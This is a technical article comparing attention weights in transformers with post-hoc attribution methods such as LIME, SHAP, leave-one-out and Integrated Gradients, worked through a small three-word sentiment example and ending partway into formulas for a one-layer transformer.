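# LIME, SHAP and attention weights: what post-hoc attribution says about transformer attention

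## Attention weights and the question they seem to answer

A transformer is a neural network that handles text, images or other data as a sequence of small pieces, and moves information between the pieces by a kind of averaging known as attention. For each average, the network computes attention weights, which are non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set each piece's share. Post-hoc attribution methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, score how much each part of an input contributed to one of a trained model's outputs. Attention weights resemble these scores because both assign a number to every word and can be used to highlight some words in a sentence. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights also show how much each word contributed to the output.

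Since the transformer was introduced, researchers have hoped that its attention weights could explain its decisions. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, presented the transformer as a translation system and remarked in passing that attention "could yield more interpretable models", since parts of it seemed to track the grammar and meaning of the sentence. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the work that followed, in which visualisation tools mapped the weights and researchers found units that linked a verb to its object ("baked" to "cake") or a pronoun to its referent ("her" to "lawyer"). Few researchers stated the underlying assumption that a heavily attended word must matter to the decision. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists the map of attention weights as the most-cited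 attribution candidate for transformers, and *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that attention weights often serve as explanations for transformers that process images.

### What one attention head computes

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training (512 in the original model), and adds a second list that encodes the token's position. From then on the network works only with the resulting lists, or vectors.

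An attention head updates a token's vector with information from other tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. The head uses the query of the token receiving information and the keys and value vectors of the tokens that may supply it. To calculate a raw score for each supplying token, it takes the dot product of the query and that token's key (multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products), then divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The division keeps the scores from growing too large.

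The softmax function turns the raw scores into weights. It raises the number $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, for instance, give exponentials of about 6, 3 and 1, and so weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $q$ for the query, and $k_t$ and $v_t$ for the key and value vector of token $t$, the whole computation is

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \text{head output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t .$$

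The output of a head is a weighted average of value vectors. Each token adds the product of its attention weight $\alpha_t$ and its value vector $v_t$, so a token with a large weight adds almost nothing if its value vector is close to zero.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes an attention head as moving information from one token's position to another, and separates this into two parts that can change independently. The query and key matrices determine which tokens the information comes from, and a picture of attention weights shows only this part. The value matrix and the output matrix that follows it determine what information moves and what effect it has on arrival.

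Each layer has several heads working in parallel, eight in the original transformer, and each head has its own matrices and therefore its own attention weights. The layer also contains a small network that processes each token's vector separately. The output of one layer is the input of the next. BERT-base, a text model studied in much of the research on attention, has 12 layers of 12 heads. For a 20-token sentence, it produces 2,880 sets of attention weights, one for every head and receiving token. Anyone who wants a single number per word has to choose among these sets or merge them.

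### Three words and one head

A very small model is enough to show where weights and contributions part ways. Suppose a sentiment classifier has one layer and one head, and its input is three words from a film review: "plot", "dull" and "charming". One fixed query gives them attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A final linear step, written $w$, converts the head's output into a single number, positive for a favourable review and negative for an unfavourable one. Since the step is linear, it can just as well act on the value vectors one at a time:

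$$f = w \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = \sum_t \alpha_t \,(w \cdot v_t).$$

Here $w \cdot v_t$ is what a token's value vector would contribute to the output if its attention weight were 1. Let this value be 0, −2 and +3 for the three tokens. Multiplying each value by the token's attention weight gives its weighted contribution.

| Word | Attention weight | Push on the output | Weighted contribution |
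|---|---|---|---|
| plot | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 0.3 | −2 | −0.6 |
| charming | 0.1 | +3 | +0.3 |
| Sum | 1.0 | | −0.3 |

The classifier rates the review as negative, and the only negative term comes from "dull". "Plot" receives 60 per cent of the attention but adds nothing to the sum. "Charming" receives a third as much attention as "dull" but has half the effect, in the opposite direction. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) study a bigger model of the same general design, with several heads, and highlight this same case, in which a later stage of the model can cancel what a token contributes, however high its attention weight.

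Although "plot" adds nothing to the sum, it still affects the output by taking weight from the other two words, because the weights must total 1. If "plot" is deleted and everything else stays fixed, the softmax gives "dull" 0.75 and "charming" 0.25, keeping their three-to-one ratio. The output falls to 0.75 × (−2) + 0.25 × 3 = −0.75. Replacing "plot" with a neutral placeholder may give a different result again, depending on the placeholder's own key and value vector. Even in a model this small, the importance of "plot" depends on what its absence means, and attribution methods define absence differently.

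Something similar to the "plot" case occurs in real transformers. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran 992 sequences from Wikipedia through BERT-base and compared the attention weight on each token with the length of the vector it multiplies. The separator, a marker that ends each paragraph in BERT's input format, receives very large weights, but its vectors tend to be short where its weights are large. The rank correlation between the two is −0.69, where −1 would mean perfectly opposite order. The product is therefore small, and the heads add little from the separator to a token's representation. Kobayashi and colleagues take this as support for an earlier hypothesis that a head attends to the separator in order to do nothing, since its weights must sum to one. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so the weight says almost nothing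 about the size of the vector it multiplies. Vector length measures only how much a head adds to a token's representation, and later layers may use or ignore that addition.

### Where a head reads, and what changed the answer

An attribution score is meant to measure how much one part of the input contributed to a particular output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes the scores for a text of $n$ tokens as a list of real numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, call a method post-hoc if it works on a model after training, and local if it explains a single prediction rather than the model's general behaviour. They also warn that, because post-hoc methods work from outside the model, their explanations may not reflect the real basis of the prediction.

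Attention weights are the numbers a head multiplies its value vectors by, so they record exactly where the head takes information from. But people who colour the words of a sentence by attention weight usually want to know which inputs changed the answer. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) reviewed the literature on attention as explanation and found that this was often the goal, stated or not. They argue that anyone with this goal should use a method built for it.

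Their main reason is that attention weights describe one point on the path from the input words to the output, while attribution methods typically take in the whole path. By that point, the vector at a word's position may already hold information from other words. If the sentiment model had a second layer, a large weight there on the position of "plot" might really be a weight on information that came from "dull". A simpler problem is that attention weights lack a sign, so the weights 0.3 and 0.1 don't show that "dull" and "charming" pull the verdict in opposite directions.

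Kadem and Zheng describe the distinction as one between factual and counterfactual explanation. Attention weights give a factual explanation by showing what the model attended to. Removing a head and measuring the change in the output gives a counterfactual one, since it shows what would have happened without that head. Inferring a counterfactual explanation from attention weights requires an extra assumption, roughly that all the value vectors matter equally, which is false for both the three-word model and BERT's separator.

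Attention can pick out the right word and still explain little. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, a text that mentions an Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". The model continues with "Sally". Their earlier tracing method had explained this by attention to the first "Sally", an explanation they now call not useful because it leaves open why the heads attended to that token and not another. They therefore broke the raw attention scores into parts and found that the heads were matching on names in general and on names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunt names. Attention weights and attribution scores alone would not have shown which features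 the heads were matching on.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the vocabulary that most later work uses. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

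Colouring the three words by attention weight makes "plot" the darkest. This is an unfaithful explanation of the verdict, but it probably does little harm, because few readers would accept "plot" as the reason for a bad review. If we swap the numbers for "plot" and "dull", then "dull" has weight 0.6 and push 0, while "plot" has weight 0.3 and push −2, perhaps because "plot" appeared mostly in bad reviews during training. The output is still −0.3. The colouring now looks right because "dull" is the darkest word, but it hides that the negative verdict comes from "plot", which expresses no opinion.

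Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They describe a judge who sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. For the same reason, they want faithfulness measured without any human judgement.

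They are equally wary of inferring that an explanation is faithful because it helps users. A system could highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, rely on the model when it is right and make better decisions, although the highlights have no connection to the model's computation.

That leaves indirect testing. For example, researchers delete the words an explanation marks as important and measure how much the output changes. Sun points out that each test depends on its own assumptions and that conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a search for counterexamples will eventually succeed. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs, and attention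 weights should be evaluated in the same way.

Four kinds of evidence bear on that. Definitions and proofs establish what must hold for every model that meets their assumptions, though those assumptions can be as narrow as a single layer. Experiments that change the attention weights inside a model show how far the output depends on them. Tests that remove words from the input, or add a clue whose influence the experimenter already knows, address faithfulness most directly. However, Bastings and Filippova warn that text with words removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Studies of human readers and applied systems can measure plausibility and usefulness, but a heat map of random words could in principle do well on both.

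## How LIME, SHAP and gradient methods are defined

Deleting "plot" from the three-word review lowered the output from −0.3 to −0.75, even though "plot" adds nothing to the sum when present. An attribution method has to summarize such effects in one number per word, so it needs a rule for what the model receives when a word is absent. Sarpong and Commey argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method rests on choices like this one, and that many disputes over which explanation is right arise because the methods make different choices.

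Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and showed that it has the same form as LIME and several other methods. Each of them approximates the model around a single input by a sum over its $n$ words:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i .$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if word $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and the list $z$ is called a mask. The constant $\phi_0$ is the approximate output for an empty input, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of word $i$. The methods differ in how they compute $\phi_i$.

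The three-word model is small enough that we can list every mask. As before, deleting a word redistributes its attention to the remaining words in proportion to their weights. An empty review has nothing to average, so we set its output to 0.

| Words present | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 0 |
| plot | 1 | 0 |
| dull | 1 | −2 |
| charming | 1 | +3 |
| plot, dull | 0.67, 0.33 | −0.67 |
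| plot, charming | 0.86, 0.14 | +0.43 |
| dull, charming | 0.75, 0.25 | −0.75 |
| all three | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.30 |

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. LIME makes many copies of a text, each with some words removed, and records the classifier's output for every copy. It then fits a linear surrogate model that predicts the output from which words are present, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the attribution scores.

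One example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME attributed its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The explanation looked absurd, but it was useful because it showed that the classifier had learned the formatting of the posts.

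In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

where $x_z$ is the text $x$ with the words that mask $z$ marks as absent taken out, $f(x_z)$ is the classifier's output for it, and $\pi(z)$ is the closeness weight. The term $\Omega(g)$ penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to infinity for any surrogate that uses more than $K$ words. Finding the best $K$ words exactly is intractable, so they pick them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives small coefficients to zero, and then fit the coefficients of those words by least squares.

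The software for text works slightly differently. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, go through its default settings. For each of 5,000 copies, LIME draws a number $s$ between 1 and $n$, the number of distinct words, with equal probability. It picks $s$ words at random and deletes every occurrence of them, so a review that contains "good" ten times loses all ten at once. The closeness weight depends on the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, here the copy's mask and the mask of the full text. For masks, this distance depends only on how many words are missing, and the weight becomes

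$$\pi(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/n}\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls. Its default is 0.25 (25 in the code, which multiplies distances by 100). A copy missing half of its words gets a weight of 0.50, and one missing nine tenths gets 0.02. Since $s$ is equally likely to take any value, the average copy is missing about half of its words. LIME's "local" neighborhood therefore includes texts that a reader would consider badly damaged.

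This last step uses ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared coefficients, instead of limiting the number of words. With 5,000 copies and a few dozen words, the penalty is too small to matter much, and Mardaoui and Garreau drop it from their analysis.

The simplest version of such a fit on the three-word review uses all eight masks and weights them equally. Each coefficient is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it. For "plot" this is −0.13 − 0.06, or about −0.20. The coefficients for "dull" and "charming" are −1.79 and +1.26.

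With LIME's default sampling and closeness weights, and no penalty, the scores are −0.42, −1.79 and +0.23. "Charming" loses four fifths of its score because LIME gives more weight to two-word copies, in which "charming" shares the attention with another word, than to copies in which it stands alone. If we reduce the bandwidth to 0.15, its score becomes −0.24, which would make "charming" evidence for a bad review. This happens because two-word copies have a lower average output than one-word copies (−0.33 against +0.33), and a narrow fit attributes this difference to every word present.

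Mardaoui and Garreau saw the same thing with the real software. In one document, the score of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

Their overall verdict on LIME is more favorable than this suggests. They prove that, for a linear model, a word's score is approximately the model's coefficient for that word times the word's value in the input, and that for simple decision trees LIME gives large scores to the words that determine the outcome. They also prove that the scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of each model's scores, up to sampling noise. None of the models in these proofs contains attention, but a method that failed on them would be hard to trust on a transformer.

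Ribeiro and colleagues warn that if the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, whatever weights are chosen. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the user. In the equal-weight fit above, the surrogate predicts −0.40 for the full review, where the model gives −0.30, and +0.33 for the empty one, where the model gives 0.

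### Shapley values and SHAP

SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among players who may contribute more or less depending on who else takes part. In a text the players are the words, and a payoff function $p(S)$ gives the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ count as present. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[p(S \cup \{i\}) - p(S)\bigr],$$

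where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words and $|S|$ is the number of words in $S$. The bracket is the change in output when word $i$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction in front is easier to understand if the words arrive one at a time in random order, because it is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ arrive before word $i$. The Shapley value is the average change that a word causes on arrival.

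Three words can be added in six orders. "Plot" comes first in two of them and leaves the output at 0. It comes last in another two and raises the output from −0.75 to −0.30, a change of +0.45. In one order it follows only "dull" and dilutes that word's effect, a change of +1.33. In the remaining order it follows only "charming" and dilutes that word's effect, a change of −2.57. The average is −0.06, which is close to zero even though two of the changes are large and in opposite directions. The same calculation gives −1.65 for "dull" and +1.40 for "charming".

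The three scores sum to −0.30, the difference between the outputs for the full and the empty review. This property is called efficiency and is one of four axioms for the Shapley value. Symmetry requires equal scores for two players who make the same difference to every set of the other players. The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for a player who never changes the payoff. Linearity requires that when two payoff functions are added, each player's scores are added too. Shapley proved that, for payoff functions that assign 0 to the empty set, the Shapley value is the only formula that satisfies all four axioms.

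Lundberg and Lee restated this result in terms of properties of explanations. Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness requires a score of zero for anything absent from the original input. Consistency requires that if a word makes at least as much difference in one model as in another, whatever other words are present, its score in the first model must be at least as high as in the other. They prove that, among explanations of the additive form above, only Shapley values have all three properties.

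The proof takes the payoff function as given, so the axioms provide no basis for choosing one. They also don't make scores easy to interpret. The value vector of "plot" has no effect on the output, but "plot" can still receive a nonzero score. It changes the output whenever it takes attention from another word, so the dummy axiom does not require its score to be zero.

The weighted contributions of the three words (0, −0.6 and +0.3) also sum to −0.3, but they are very different from the Shapley values. They use only the attention weights from the full review, whereas Shapley values also average over shorter reviews, in which "charming" can have a weight of 0.14, 0.25 or 1. If deleting a word did not change the other attention weights, the output would be a sum of weighted contributions, and Shapley values and linear fits would both return those contributions. The entire discrepancy in this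 example comes from the softmax redistributing attention when words are deleted.

### One set of outputs, several sets of scores

The equal-weight fit and the Shapley formula used the same eight outputs. Lundberg and Lee explain how the two calculations are related. They prove that LIME's regression yields exact Shapley values if we remove the penalty, fit all masks and weight each set of words by

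$$\pi_{\text{SHAP}}(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)} .$$

KernelSHAP uses these weights. For the empty and the full text, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so in practice the surrogate must match the model's output exactly in those two cases. For a ten-word text, a mask that keeps one word or nine gets 70 times the weight of a mask that keeps five. LIME's closeness weights are high only near the full text, so LIME does not in general produce Shapley values.

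With three words, the formula gives each of the six partial reviews a weight of one third. KernelSHAP then differs from the equal-weight fit only in having to match 0 for the empty review and −0.30 for the full one. The equal-weight scores sum to −0.72, but the true difference between the full and empty reviews is −0.30. KernelSHAP corrects this 0.42 gap by adding 0.14 to each score, which changes −0.20, −1.79 and +1.26 to −0.06, −1.65 and +1.40.

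The same difference appears in how the methods average each word's effects. A word has four possible effects, depending on which of the other two words are present. The equal-weight fit gives each effect a weight of one quarter, which produces what game theorists call the Banzhaf value. The Shapley formula gives a weight of one third to the effect when neither of the other words is present, one third to the effect when both are, and one sixth to each of the two effects when only one is. Both averages are reasonable ways to summarise a model in which a word's effect depends on the other words.

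### What stands in for an absent word

Most models cannot accept an input with missing parts, so those parts have to be filled in. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* distinguishes three common payoff functions. In the formulas, $x_S$ stands for the parts of the input that are present, $\bar S$ for the set of absent parts, $X$ for a random input from the data and $x'$ for a fixed reference input.

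$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{marginal:} \quad & p(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \\
\text{conditional:} \quad & p(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] \\
\text{single reference:} \quad & p(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})
\end{aligned}
$$

The marginal payoff function replaces removed features with values from other inputs, whether or not they fit the remaining features, and averages the outputs. The conditional payoff function averages only over inputs that match the remaining features. For text, this would require something like a second language model to propose words that suit the context. The single-reference payoff function always uses the same replacement.

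Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional payoff function, then simplify it for computation. If the parts of the input are statistically independent, the conditional average equals the marginal one. If the model is also linear, each absent part can be replaced with its average value, which gives a single reference input. Words in a sentence are not independent and transformers are not linear, so both simplifications introduce error for language models. KernelSHAP uses the marginal payoff function by default.

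The choice of payoff function can decide whether a word gets any credit. Suppose "dull" and "plodding" always occur together in the data, and a model uses only "dull". The marginal payoff function gives "plodding" a score of zero, while the conditional one splits the credit equally between the two words, because the presence of "plodding" implies that "dull" is there too. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute among statisticians over this choice. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the marginal version for almost all purposes, because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the marginal one tests the model on inputs that never occur. If the goal is to find out what the model used, zero seems the right score for "plodding", but it comes from testing the model on reviews that contain only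 one of the two words.

Text tools usually delete the word or insert a single filler. Mardaoui and Garreau describe LIME as deleting words, while Lopardo and colleagues, who apply it to a small transformer, replace them with the model's unknown-word token. This choice can change the scores considerably, as the three-word model shows. A placeholder with a raw attention score of 0, the same as that of "charming", and a value vector of zero adds nothing to the output but still takes up some attention. If it replaces each absent word, the Shapley values become +0.10, −0.99 and +0.60. They still sum to −0.30, but "plot" has changed sign and the other two scores have shrunk by about half.

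### Leave-one-out

Leave-one-out (or occlusion, when it covers up part of an image) is the simplest of these methods. The score of a word is the output for the full text minus the output without that word:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}).$$

Deleting words from the three-word review gives scores of +0.45 for "plot", −0.73 for "dull" and +0.37 for "charming". "Plot" has the most favourable score because without it "dull" would get even more attention.

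The score of +0.45 correctly measures the effect of deleting "plot" from the full review. It is also one of the four effects that go into the Shapley value of "plot", the one for adding the word after all the others. Leave-one-out uses only this effect, and its scores need not sum to any particular value (here they sum to +0.09). It can also miss words that matter. If a review contains two words that are each enough to determine the prediction, deleting either one changes nothing, so both score zero.

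| Method | plot | dull | charming | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted contribution | 0 | −0.60 | +0.30 | −0.30 |
| Leave-one-out | +0.45 | −0.73 | +0.37 | +0.09 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | −0.20 | −1.79 | +1.26 | −0.72 |
| Linear fit, LIME's default weights | −0.42 | −1.79 | +0.23 | −1.98 |
| Shapley, deletion | −0.06 | −1.65 | +1.40 | −0.30 |
| Shapley, neutral placeholder | +0.10 | −0.99 | +0.60 | −0.30 |

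"Dull" has the largest score by magnitude in every row, and that score is always negative. The methods therefore identify the same main reason for the prediction but differ on nearly everything else, including the sign of "plot".

### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

Gradient methods use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the input changes very slightly, instead of removing parts of the input. A single backward pass through the neural network computes it for all inputs. Because a word cannot change slightly, the gradient is taken with respect to the word's embedding. For a token with embedding $e_t$, the gradient $\nabla_{e_t} f$ is a list with one number for each entry of the embedding.

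To get one score per token, researchers have to collapse this list. Lopardo and colleagues go through the usual options: the mean of the entries, the sum of their absolute values (the L1 norm), and the square root of the sum of their squares (the L2 norm). Both norms measure sensitivity and can never be negative, so like attention weights they cannot tell "dull" from "charming". Gradient times input takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding instead,

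$$\phi_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t} f ,$$

which can have either sign. In one film review that Lopardo and colleagues analyse, all the methods they compare single out the word "questionable" as highly significant, but only LIME and gradient times input mark it as negative.

Gradient times input estimates how much the output changes between an embedding of zero and the actual input by extending the slope at the actual input in a straight line. The estimate is exact if the model is linear. Otherwise it can be far off, because the output may level out near the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 0.993, and the whole increase is due to $x$. But the curve is almost flat at $x = 1$, so the gradient and gradient times input are both only 0.034.

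Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to solve this problem. The method starts at a reference input $x'$, moves to the actual input $x$ in a straight line and adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + r\,(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, dr .$$

Here $x_i$ is a single entry of an embedding, and a token's score is the sum of its entries' scores. The variable $r$ is the fraction of the path already covered. At every point on the path, the rate at which the output changes is the sum over all entries of $(x_i - x_i')$ times the gradient for that entry. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change, so the scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it corresponds to the efficiency property of Shapley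 values. In the example above, the scores sum to the full 0.993.

The reference input matters as much here as the payoff function does for SHAP. For the function $x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), the reference (0, 0) gives each variable a score of one half. With (1, 0) as the reference, only $x_2$ changes, so it gets a score of 1 and $x_1$ gets 0. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest the zero embedding as a reference for text, and advise checking that the model's output there is close to zero. Neither the zero embedding nor the points on the way to it correspond to words, so part of every score comes from inputs that did not occur in training.

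Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same reference. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, with zero as the reference for both variables. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole score of 1. The Shapley formula switches each variable from 0 to its full value in one step. Switching only one variable leaves the minimum at 0, so each gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

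DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation also work backwards through the network, but they replace the gradient with their own rules. They start from the output and divide it among the neurons of each layer in turn, keeping the total the same. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, both methods can assign different scores to two networks that give identical outputs for every input. The researchers consider this a flaw and call the property it violates implementation invariance.

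Gradients and Integrated Gradients are implementation invariant. So are Shapley values, leave-one-out and (apart from sampling noise) LIME, provided that words are removed from the input and not inside the network. Attention weights are not implementation invariant, because they can change when the model's output doesn't. Suppose we add a second head to the three-word model and multiply its output by zero in the final step. The attention weights averaged over both heads may change considerably, but the model's output stays the same, as does every score that depends only on outputs and gradients.

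### Absent in what sense, compared with what

| Method | An absent word is | The score compares | Model evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME for text | deleted or replaced by a filler | random partial texts, with more weight on the fuller ones | 5,000 by default |
| SHAP | whatever the payoff function supplies | outputs with and without the word, over all orders of arrival | $2^n$ for exact values |
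| Leave-one-out | deleted or replaced by a filler | the full text and the text without that word | $n + 1$ |
| Gradient | never absent | the full text and a tiny change to one embedding | one forward and one backward pass |
| Gradient times input | a zero embedding, by extrapolation | the full text and a straight-line forecast | one forward and one backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | the reference input | the full text and the reference, along a straight line | 20 to 300 gradients |

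Attribution methods that measure different quantities need not agree, and in practice they often don't. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of importance. This result reveals little about the models unless the methods are compared on the same terms. Before treating a disagreement as real, Sarpong and Commey would first check that both methods explain the same number (a raw score or a probability, for instance) and divide the input into the same units, then compare payoff functions and reference inputs, and then estimate the sampling error.

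Their ten-item checklist for published studies includes the same information, along with the results of faithfulness and stability tests. These requirements are modest, but a heat map labelled "SHAP" does not meet them without a stated payoff function, nor does an attention map without a description of which layers and heads it shows and how they are merged.

### Shapley values for thousands of tokens

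Computing an exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the input. Twenty words have about a million subsets, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* puts the limit for exact calculation at roughly that size. In a current vision-language model (a transformer that processes both images and text), a single image can be more than a thousand tokens, and a thousand tokens have about $10^{301}$ subsets.

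Shapley values are usually estimated by sampling. One approach draws random orders of arrival, adds the tokens one at a time and averages the change in output that each token produces. Each order takes about $n$ model evaluations and gives one measurement per token. The variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of orders. KernelSHAP instead fits its regression to a random sample of masks. Lundberg and Lee found that it needs fewer evaluations for similar accuracy, but Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, report that a good estimate still takes thousands of model evaluations per input. Recent work therefore reduces the number of players, changes how tokens are removed, or trains a second network to predict the scores.

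In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) study models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos, and reduce the number of players by treating each whole frame and each word as one player. They remove a frame by setting its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with blank space. The calculation was still so slow that they used only 50 or 60 questions from each of four datasets. Across six models, the average frame received a smaller score than the average word, and in five of the six the video as a whole contributed less than its share.

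They conclude that the models underuse video. But part of the gap between the scores of single frames and single words may arise because neighbouring frames are often nearly identical, and the Shapley formula divides credit among interchangeable inputs. If 180 frames show the same kitchen, each will have a small score even in a model that relies heavily on images of the kitchen.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues use all three shortcuts. They group neighbouring image patches into larger players and remove tokens by setting the attention weights on them to zero, the same deletion rule as in the three-word example. For each training example, they run the model on a sample of masks and compute KernelSHAP estimates from the outputs. They then train a small network, Seq2SHAP, to predict those estimates from the model's internal vectors. Explaining a new input takes two runs of the large model and one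 of the small network, which makes the method 187 times faster than KernelSHAP.

Their payoff function measures how far a set of tokens moves the output towards the answer the model would give from the text alone, rather than their support for the model's answer. A positive score marks a token that moves the model towards guessing without the image. From these scores they calculate one figure for each prediction, which is high when the text dominates. On a benchmark designed to expose such guessing, they sorted the predictions of nine models into ten equal groups by this figure. Accuracy was 96 per cent in the lowest group and 15 per cent in the highest.

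That is strong evidence that the overall figure reflects something real about errors, but weaker evidence for any single token's score, since inaccuracies in individual scores can cancel out in the averages that make up the figure. Seq2SHAP also learns from noisy sampled estimates, and its predictions are a step further from the Shapley formula than those estimates are.

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) compute SHAP values without sampling in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*. Their model, SHAPformer, forecasts electricity demand from past demand, the calendar and the weather. It divides these inputs into few enough groups to evaluate every subset, and blocks attention to the groups that are absent. On real data from a German grid operator, one explanation took 0.6 seconds. The permutation method from the SHAP software, applied to an ordinary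 transformer with ten random orders, took 484 seconds and gave only an approximation.

Blocking attention is appealing for transformers because no filler has to replace the missing part. But a model trained only on complete inputs may produce odd outputs when part is missing, just as it may when given an odd filler. Hertel and colleagues therefore train SHAPformer on inputs with missing groups. Its forecast errors are about 1 per cent larger than those of the ordinary transformer, and training takes several times as long. On artificial data for which they could calculate the correct explanation, its importance scores were more accurate than those of the permutation method, although it underestimated the effect of the month. The scores are "exact" only for these groups and this way of removing them, and the method cannot explain a transformer that was not trained on inputs with gaps.

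## Exact formulas for a one-layer transformer

For a single-layer transformer, Lopardo and colleagues derive explicit formulas for gradient and LIME attribution scores, which contain the attention weights and value vectors. They did this because the debate over whether attention explains a model's predictions had rested mostly on experiments, which they thought gave neither side a solid theoretical basis.

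Their model is a larger version of the three-word classifier. It judges film reviews of up to 256 tokens, and fills the unused positions of a shorter review with the unknown-word token. Each head has one query, which comes from an extra token that stands for the text as a whole. The head averages the value vectors, a linear step turns the average into a number, and the output is the mean of these numbers over the $K$ heads:

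$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_t \alpha_t^{(i)}\,\bigl(w^{(i)}\cdot v_t^{(i)}\bigr).$$

A positive output means a favourable review. The model has no further layers, no network that processes each token separately, and no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). Lopardo and colleagues tried adding skip connections, but performance did not improve. The softmax is therefore the only step that stops the output from being a plain sum over words.

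The output is a mean over heads, so its gradient and LIME scores are the means of the individual heads' gradients and LIME scores, and it is enough to study one head. Let $u_t = w \cdot v_t$ be the push of token $t$. The head's output is then $f = \sum_t \alpha_t u_t$, the average push weighted by attention.

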